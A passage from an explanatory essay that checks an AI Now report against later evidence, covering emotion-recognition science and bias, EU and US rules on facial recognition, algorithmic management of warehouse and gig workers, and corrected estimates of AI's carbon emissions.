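Some psychologists think Barrett's review applies the wrong standard. Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two colleagues replied in the same journal that most scientists consider expressions meaningful even though they don't match six emotions one to one. They proposed measuring voice, posture and head movements along with the face. If they are right, the failure of simple face-reading software might be weak evidence against a system that uses all of these.

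The best evidence for their side is *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), which analyzed thousands of natural reactions to 2,185 videos in North America, Europe and Japan. From people's expressions, the researchers could predict the average emotion that a video produced "with remarkable accuracy", and facial movements had largely the same meaning across the cultures. But individuals varied a great deal. A film studio that wants to know how audiences react to a scene could use such a system. An employer needs to know about one applicant, and an average doesn't help much with that. (Cowen, who also worked on this study, founded Hume AI, a company that sells emotion-measuring software.)

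General-purpose AI models now do well on the standard tests. In 2025 Benjamin Nelson and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 matched or beat people at labeling the emotions in a well-known set of faces. Current models are much stronger. But the faces in that set belong to actors posing emotions, so a high score means the model agrees with people about what a pose is meant to convey.

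*Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) argues that researchers have long confused this with accuracy about what someone feels. Even skilled actors don't pose the same emotion consistently. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) reports that when actors worked from detailed scenarios, only three of 13 emotions showed moderate reliability and specificity.

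Posed faces also appear in training data. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) sampled 761 images from two large collections that were supposed to show natural expressions, and judged 40.9 percent of them to be posed. Their method was rough because they relied on clues such as a plain background or a recognizable actor.

They then ran two models trained on these collections on a different set of photographs, which people had labeled by race. Among the faces that the models scored as angry, sad, contemptuous or disgusted, 23.4 percent of white faces were smiling, compared with 33 percent of Black faces and 37.7 percent of Southeast Asian faces. This fits Rhue's result, although part of the gap could arise if some groups smiled more in the photographs. The models were also a few years old when the paper came out.

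Software that reads emotions from voice or text has the same problems. EmoNet-Voice, a 2025 benchmark in which experts judged the emotion in computer-generated speech, found that models detected anger much more easily than quieter states such as concentration. Nobody felt the emotions in the recordings, so this benchmark also measures how well models agree with listeners.

Rebecca Dorn and colleagues (2025) tested emotion detection in text by comparing tweets in African American Vernacular English with tweets in general American English. Black speakers of the dialect labeled the dialect tweets. Models based on GPT and BERT, two families of language model, wrongly detected anger more than twice as often in the dialect. One popular emotion classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 25 percent in general American English to 60 percent in the dialect. Since HireVue and its competitors now mainly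 analyze words, this bias may matter more for applicants than the bias in face-reading software.

### Where to draw the line

Some uses of affect recognition help the person using it. Microsoft kept emotion inference for Seeing AI, its app that describes surroundings to blind people. In a 2019 trial with 71 autistic children, those who practiced at home with smart glasses that named expressions improved more in social skills than those who had only their usual therapy. Barrett and colleagues caution that training people to recognize standard expressions hasn't carried over well to real life.

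AI Now's ban wouldn't apply to these uses, because nobody uses them to make important decisions about the wearer. It would cover assessments of patients' pain, where it is hardest to defend. PainChek, an app used in care homes, looks for facial movements linked to pain in people with dementia who can't describe it. The alternative is a carer's guess, which may be worse. Requiring proof that such a product works seems better here than banning it.

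Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment, so HireVue's original product would now be illegal in the EU. The medical exception is narrow under the guidelines, and employers can't use it to monitor staff for stress or burnout. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions under the act, so the ban doesn't cover systems that warn drowsy drivers.

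| Use | AI Now report | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ban | Ban |
| Judging pupils' performance | Ban | Ban |
| Setting insurance prices | Ban | Legal, but high-risk |
| Assessing patients' pain | Ban | Outside the ban |
| Questioning by police or border officers | Not named, though clearly an important decision | Legal, but high-risk |

High-risk systems will need risk management, human oversight and technical documentation. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. The amendment did not change the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. Since August 2026, anyone who uses emotion recognition legally must generally tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for detecting crime.

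The Commission's guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as the face, voice or gait. The ban therefore does not stop an employer from using a language model to guess an applicant's mood from a written answer. That is a large gap, given what Dorn and colleagues found.

Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine violators up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, but no fine over emotion recognition is publicly known. The clearest enforcement came earlier, under data protection law, when Hungary's privacy regulator fined Budapest Bank 250 million forints (more than €600,000) in 2022 for using software that analyzed customers' emotions on recorded calls. The United States has no comparable federal ban.

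### The facial recognition moratorium

Facial recognition raises a different problem, because it often works. That may be why AI Now asked only for a moratorium on it. San Francisco banned city agencies from using it in 2019, and Somerville, Oakland and Berkeley followed that year. In 2020, Portland, Oregon, banned it for city agencies and also for shops and other private businesses open to the public.

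Several later restrictions didn't last. In 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval to use facial recognition, but the next year it let them use it again, with conditions. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and allowed it again for violent crime investigations in 2022. California's moratorium on facial recognition in police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. Crime had risen in many cities by then, and police argued that they were giving up a useful tool. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other forces to run searches for them despite the city's ban.

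Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act has held up better. Companies must get written consent before they scan someone's face, and people can sue for $1,000 to $5,000 if they don't. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a suit over its photo-tagging feature. In 2022 Clearview AI, which had collected billions of photographs from the internet, agreed to stop selling its face database to most private companies nationwide. Job applicants have also sued HireVue under the act. In 2024 lawmakers limited damages to one payment per person but kept the right to sue. The act dates from 2008 and exempts government agencies, which is why AI Now wanted states to write broader laws.

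Some companies also stopped selling facial recognition, for a time or to some customers. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the general facial recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to US police without a federal law governing the technology. Amazon later extended its pause indefinitely. Congress never passed such a law, and police bought from Clearview and other specialists instead. In January 2020, Detroit police had arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, because of a false match. In a 2024 settlement, the department agreed not to arrest anyone based on a match alone.

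The EU now bans police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public, except when searching for missing people or suspects in serious crimes, or responding to imminent threats. It also bans the indiscriminate scraping of photographs to build face databases. The British government, by contrast, said in January 2026 that it would increase the number of police vans with live facial recognition from 10 to 50.

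Restrictions have had the least effect at borders and in immigration enforcement. US immigration agents use a phone app, Mobile Fortify, to identify people they stop on the street. A federal rule that took effect in December 2025 lets border officers photograph every noncitizen who enters or leaves the country. US citizens can ask for a manual check of their documents, but most noncitizens can't.

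## Worker surveillance and the carbon cost of AI

The AI Now report covers workers managed by AI as well as people who work on it. It describes what it terms algorithmic management, the use of software to hire, schedule, pace, pay, discipline or dismiss workers.

### How a productivity rate works

Amazon's warehouses are the best-known case. Workers scan each item, and software logs the time. The software uses these logs to calculate each worker's tasks per hour (the "rate"), average seconds between scans, and idle time, and flags anyone who falls short of a target. A flag can lead to a warning, and repeated warnings can lead to dismissal. Little of this needs machine learning, but it lets an employer time every worker all day.

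The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), an investigation by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff, lists targets that workers reported. Some had to pick as many as 450 items an hour. Others had to heat-seal 600 small packages an hour, or one every six seconds, which adds up to 5,400 over a ten-hour shift with an hour's break.

Amazon replied that its expectations reflect what the team at each site achieves in a given week, so most people can meet them. But if fear of a warning makes everyone work faster, the expectations rise too, and if Amazon flags the slowest few percent, some workers will always be flagged.

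*How Amazon automatically tracks and fires warehouse workers for 'productivity'* (Lecher, 2019) made public a letter from a lawyer for Amazon to the National Labor Relations Board. The lawyer said that the company had fired "hundreds" of people at a Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018 for missing productivity targets. Amazon told Business Insider that the number was about 300, and that terminations had been falling there and across North America. The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time employees, so Amazon had dismissed the equivalent of 12 percent of them in about a year.

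According to the letter, the system issued warnings and dismissals by itself, though a manager could step in. Amazon then said its own lawyer had been wrong. In KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, the company said it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system fired people. The two accounts differ partly over what counts as automatic. If a manager has to act to stop a dismissal, the software has in effect made the decision.

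Canon, a contractor, expected its supply workers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia to handle 250 "lines" a shift (a line is one type of item, whatever the quantity ordered). They also had to meet a group rate of 1.2, which a former supervisor called "computer-generated", but nobody had told them how the computer calculated it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In the basement of CHOP, warehouse workers say they're held to impossible quotas* (2019), the required rate had been 1.5 a year earlier, and in 2017 only a figure above 2.0 had counted as extremely bad.

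Holidays, understaffing and new colleagues affected the group's rate, which the workers could not fully control. Supervisors wrote up one man in his first month, and each meeting about his slowness took him off the line and put him further behind. Canon eventually fired him, citing unexcused absences. This account comes from four current and former staff, and neither Canon nor the hospital answered it in detail.

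The pace may not have been unusual. A supply-chain consultant told the newspaper that 40 lines an hour had become normal in hospitals, while 250 lines over an eight-hour shift is about 31 an hour. The workers' better complaint was that they couldn't check or contest the number. UPS drivers had more protection because their union, the Teamsters, had negotiated a contract that barred the company from firing them based on its tracking data. That supports the AI Now report's view that workers need unions to contest these systems.

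### Pay on Uber and Instacart

Ride-hailing and delivery apps also use software to set pay. Uber at first paid drivers the fare minus a commission. By 2017 it was charging some riders what its software predicted they would pay, while still paying drivers for time and distance. Drivers could therefore no longer work out Uber's share from their own pay. Instacart, a grocery delivery company, counted customers' tips toward a guaranteed minimum of $10 per job, so a larger tip could reduce the amount Instacart itself paid. It dropped the practice in February 2019, after workers publicized a job for which the company had paid only 80 cents of its own money.

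In 2025, Reuben Binns and colleagues at Oxford used trip records from 258 British Uber drivers to measure the effect of a pay algorithm, which outsiders can rarely do. After Uber introduced a new pricing system in 2023, the drivers' average hourly pay before costs fell from more than £22 to just over £19, adjusted for inflation. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25 to 29 percent. The drivers had volunteered their data, so they may not be typical.

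Crawford and colleagues cautioned that platform work can have different effects in countries such as India. Most Indian workers have informal jobs without a contract or legal protection, so they may lose less by working through an app than an employee in California would, and the app records their work and pay. Since November 2025 Indian law has required platforms to contribute 1 to 2 percent of their turnover to a social security fund for gig workers.

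### Do quotas cause injuries?

In November 2019 the news organization Reveal published injury records from 23 Amazon warehouses. The warehouses had 9.6 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2018, against an industry average of 4. Senate staff later found that Amazon's workers had been nearly twice as likely to be injured as other warehouse workers in each of seven years. Amazon prefers to compare its large warehouses with others with more than 1,000 employees, which makes its injury rate look better. A high injury rate doesn't show that quotas caused the injuries.

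When Amazon stopped disciplining slow workers early in the pandemic, an internal team called Project Soteria found that injury risk fell, and it asked to make the change permanent. According to the Senate report, senior leaders refused because they worried about productivity. In 2021 another team, Project Elderwand, estimated that pickers could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift before their risk of back injury rose, according to *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data*, a news story on Senator Sanders's website. Several pickers told the Senate staff that their target was 350 items an hour. If each item counts as one movement, a picker meeting that target would reach the limit in about five and a half hours.

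Amazon's economists judged Soteria's methods flawed. The pause was a poor experiment, since the pandemic changed much else in the warehouses. Amazon also hadn't announced the pause clearly at JFK8, a New York warehouse, so some workers there still feared for their jobs, according to reporting in the AI Incident Database.

Amazon also pointed out that it had cut its rate of recordable injuries by 28 percent between 2019 and 2023 while delivering faster. But Amazon says deliveries sped up because it stored goods closer to customers, so delivery times are little guide to how fast each worker moves. The company's best evidence is a case in Washington State, where a judge heard six weeks of testimony and threw out safety citations because regulators hadn't shown that the pace of work was hazardous. However, the judge was ruling on what the regulators had proved, and they didn't have the data Amazon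 has.

Quotas and injuries are probably linked, but the strength of the link is unknown. In December 2024, Amazon settled federal citations over ergonomic hazards at ten warehouses by paying $145,000 and agreeing to safety measures nationwide.

### Quota laws and automated dismissal

California passed the first warehouse quota law in 2021. It requires large warehouse employers to describe each quota, and the penalty for missing it, to workers in writing. They can't enforce a quota that keeps people from taking breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon had passed similar laws by 2024. Senator Edward Markey's office (2024) listed two attempts at a federal version that year, but Congress passed neither.

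Whether these laws apply depends on what counts as a quota. In 2024 California fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it had no fixed quotas. It had told regulators that it compared workers with their peers, and the state's labor commissioner said this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent.

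California's drivers have had less success. Proposition 22, the ballot measure that exempted them from AB-5, survived a challenge in the state's supreme court in July 2024. It guarantees them 120 percent of the minimum wage, but only from when they accept a trip until they finish it, so they aren't paid for waiting. A law signed in October 2025 lets ride-hailing drivers unionize and bargain while remaining contractors.

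The European Union has gone further with its Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2, 2026. When the facts suggest that a platform controls a worker, the law presumes the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can demand an explanation and a review. The directive doesn't cover warehouses. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workplaces.

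American rules on automated dismissal are patchier. Since January 2025 Seattle has required a person to review an app's decision to deactivate a worker. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in October 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people. But from January 2027 the state's privacy rules require businesses that let software make such decisions to notify workers beforehand and let them opt out or appeal to a person. An employer can avoid these duties if a manager who understands the software's output both reviews it and has the authority to overrule it.

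### The 600,000-pound model

The AI Now report's best-known climate figure is that creating a single language model can emit about 600,000 pounds of carbon dioxide. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) calculated this figure for an architecture search, in which software trains thousands of candidate designs and keeps the best. Google had run the search to improve the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models.

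The search ran for 979 million training steps. The large version of the Transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on eight graphics chips. At that speed, the search would have taken 274,120 hours. The eight-chip machine drew about 1,515 watts, and data centers used another 58 percent for cooling and other overhead, for a total of 656,347 kilowatt-hours. At the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the search would have emitted 626,155 pounds, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes, including fuel.

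One ordinary training run of the same model came to 192 pounds. But the paper put both figures under the heading "Training one model", which probably helped confuse people. The press version, reprinted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Training of AI models contributes to carbon emissions* (2019), was that "training a single AI model" could emit as much as five cars. In their post *AI and Climate Change* (2019), AI Now's own researchers Dobbe and Whittaker also attributed the figure to training one model.

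The estimate was also far too high for the search itself. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) showed that the search had tested its candidates on a small version of the Transformer, which reduced the computation per step by a factor of 2.3, and in smaller batches, which reduced it by another factor of eight. These corrections lower the estimate to 33,544 pounds. Google's more efficient chips and data center reduced the actual emissions further, to 7,096 pounds, 88 times less than the original estimate.

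| What the estimate covers | Pounds of CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|
| One run, small Transformer | 26 |
| One run, large Transformer | 192 |
| One run, BERT (a Google language model) | 1,438 |
| All experiments behind one language-processing system | 78,468 |
| The search, as first estimated | 626,155 |
| The search, corrected for model and batch size | 33,544 |
| The search, on Google's equipment | 7,096 |

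Most of the people who wrote the correction worked at Google, including the three who had designed the search. They had an interest in a low number, but they were also the people who knew what they had run. Readers can check the first correction against the original paper on the search, although the details are scattered through it. The second depends on Google's own power measurements. Strubell advised on the correction.

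Her paper was right that counting a single training run leaves out most of the work. She and her colleagues found that one language-processing system's final training emitted 39 pounds, while all 4,789 training jobs behind it emitted 78,468. A search, however, doesn't have to be repeated for every model. According to Patterson and colleagues, using the improved design for just one later chatbot saved about 15 times the search's emissions.

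Fortune (2023) repeated the wrong figure after it had been corrected, giving it in metric units as 284 tonnes for training one model. By then it was too low for the largest models. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, emitted 552 tonnes. Meta's figure for the largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, is 8,930 tonnes before counting renewable energy purchases.

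### Fourteen percent by 2040

The AI Now report also cited a projection that the tech sector could produce 14 percent of global emissions by 2040. Dobbe and Whittaker took it from a 2018 paper by Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi. The projection covers phones, computers and networks as well as data centers, and it doesn't single out AI. Belkhir and Elmeligi assumed that exponential growth would continue, and they had to estimate data centers' energy use from ten-year-old data. Dobbe and Whittaker explained both limitations.

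Such projections were common then. ITIF (2020) listed several, including a Huawei researcher's 2017 warning that connected devices could use 20 percent of the world's electricity by 2025. A 2020 study in *Science* that Patterson and colleagues cited found that data centers' energy use had grown by only 6 percent since 2010, while their computing capacity had grown by 550 percent.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in 2025 that data centers used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity, and that their use had been growing by about 12 percent a year. In 2026 it estimated that their use grew 17 percent in 2025. It expects them to use roughly 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, or about 3 percent of the world's electricity.

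Even so, emissions are far below the path to the projected 14 percent. That figure is a share of 2016 emissions, so it implies about 7 billion tonnes a year. Dobbe and Whittaker attributed 45 percent of the sector's 2020 footprint to data centers, which would emit about 3 billion tonnes in 2040 if that share held. In the IEA's highest scenario, data centers emit 500 million tonnes in 2035, though this excludes emissions from making the equipment.

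The Next Web (2025) reported that data centers already produce nearly 1.5 percent of global emissions and could reach 8 percent by 2040. The 1.5 percent figure looks like the IEA's estimate of their share of electricity use. The IEA estimates that they produce about 0.5 percent of emissions from burning fuel. Local effects can be much larger. In Ireland, for example, data centers use about a fifth of the electricity.

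Dobbe and Whittaker warned that more efficient computing could lead people to use more of it. Their warning has held up well. Google's reported emissions rose by 48 percent between 2019 and 2023, according to the University of Cambridge, and Microsoft's by nearly 30 percent between 2020 and 2023.

### Training, everyday use and disclosure

Running models for users probably takes more energy than training them, though the debate in 2019 was mostly about training. Patterson and colleagues cited industry estimates that 80 to 90 percent of machine learning work was already running models for users. Each request uses little energy. Google reported in August 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, a billion prompts a day would use as much electricity in five and a half days as training GPT-3 did. Long tasks by AI agents can use much more than a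 typical prompt.

In its 2019 report, AI Now asked governments to make the AI industry publish its climate impact, and they have done so only in part. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, but they only have to share this with regulators who request it. EU rules also require data centers above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use every year, but the public sees only totals for each country and the EU.

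In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a climate disclosure rule in 2024 and stopped defending it in court a year later. California requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to publish their emissions, with a first deadline of August 10, 2026, but they don't have to report emissions from AI separately.

Outsiders still can't calculate the carbon footprint of most leading models because developers rarely publish the energy used to train a particular model or the number of requests it handles. Google published a figure for a median prompt but not the number of prompts, so nobody could use it to calculate a total. Companies can also lower their reported emissions by buying renewable energy certificates, even when a data center runs partly on gas. None of these rules requires a cloud company to count the emissions from oil that its AI helps customers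 find, a use of AI that Dobbe and Whittaker wanted governments to restrict.
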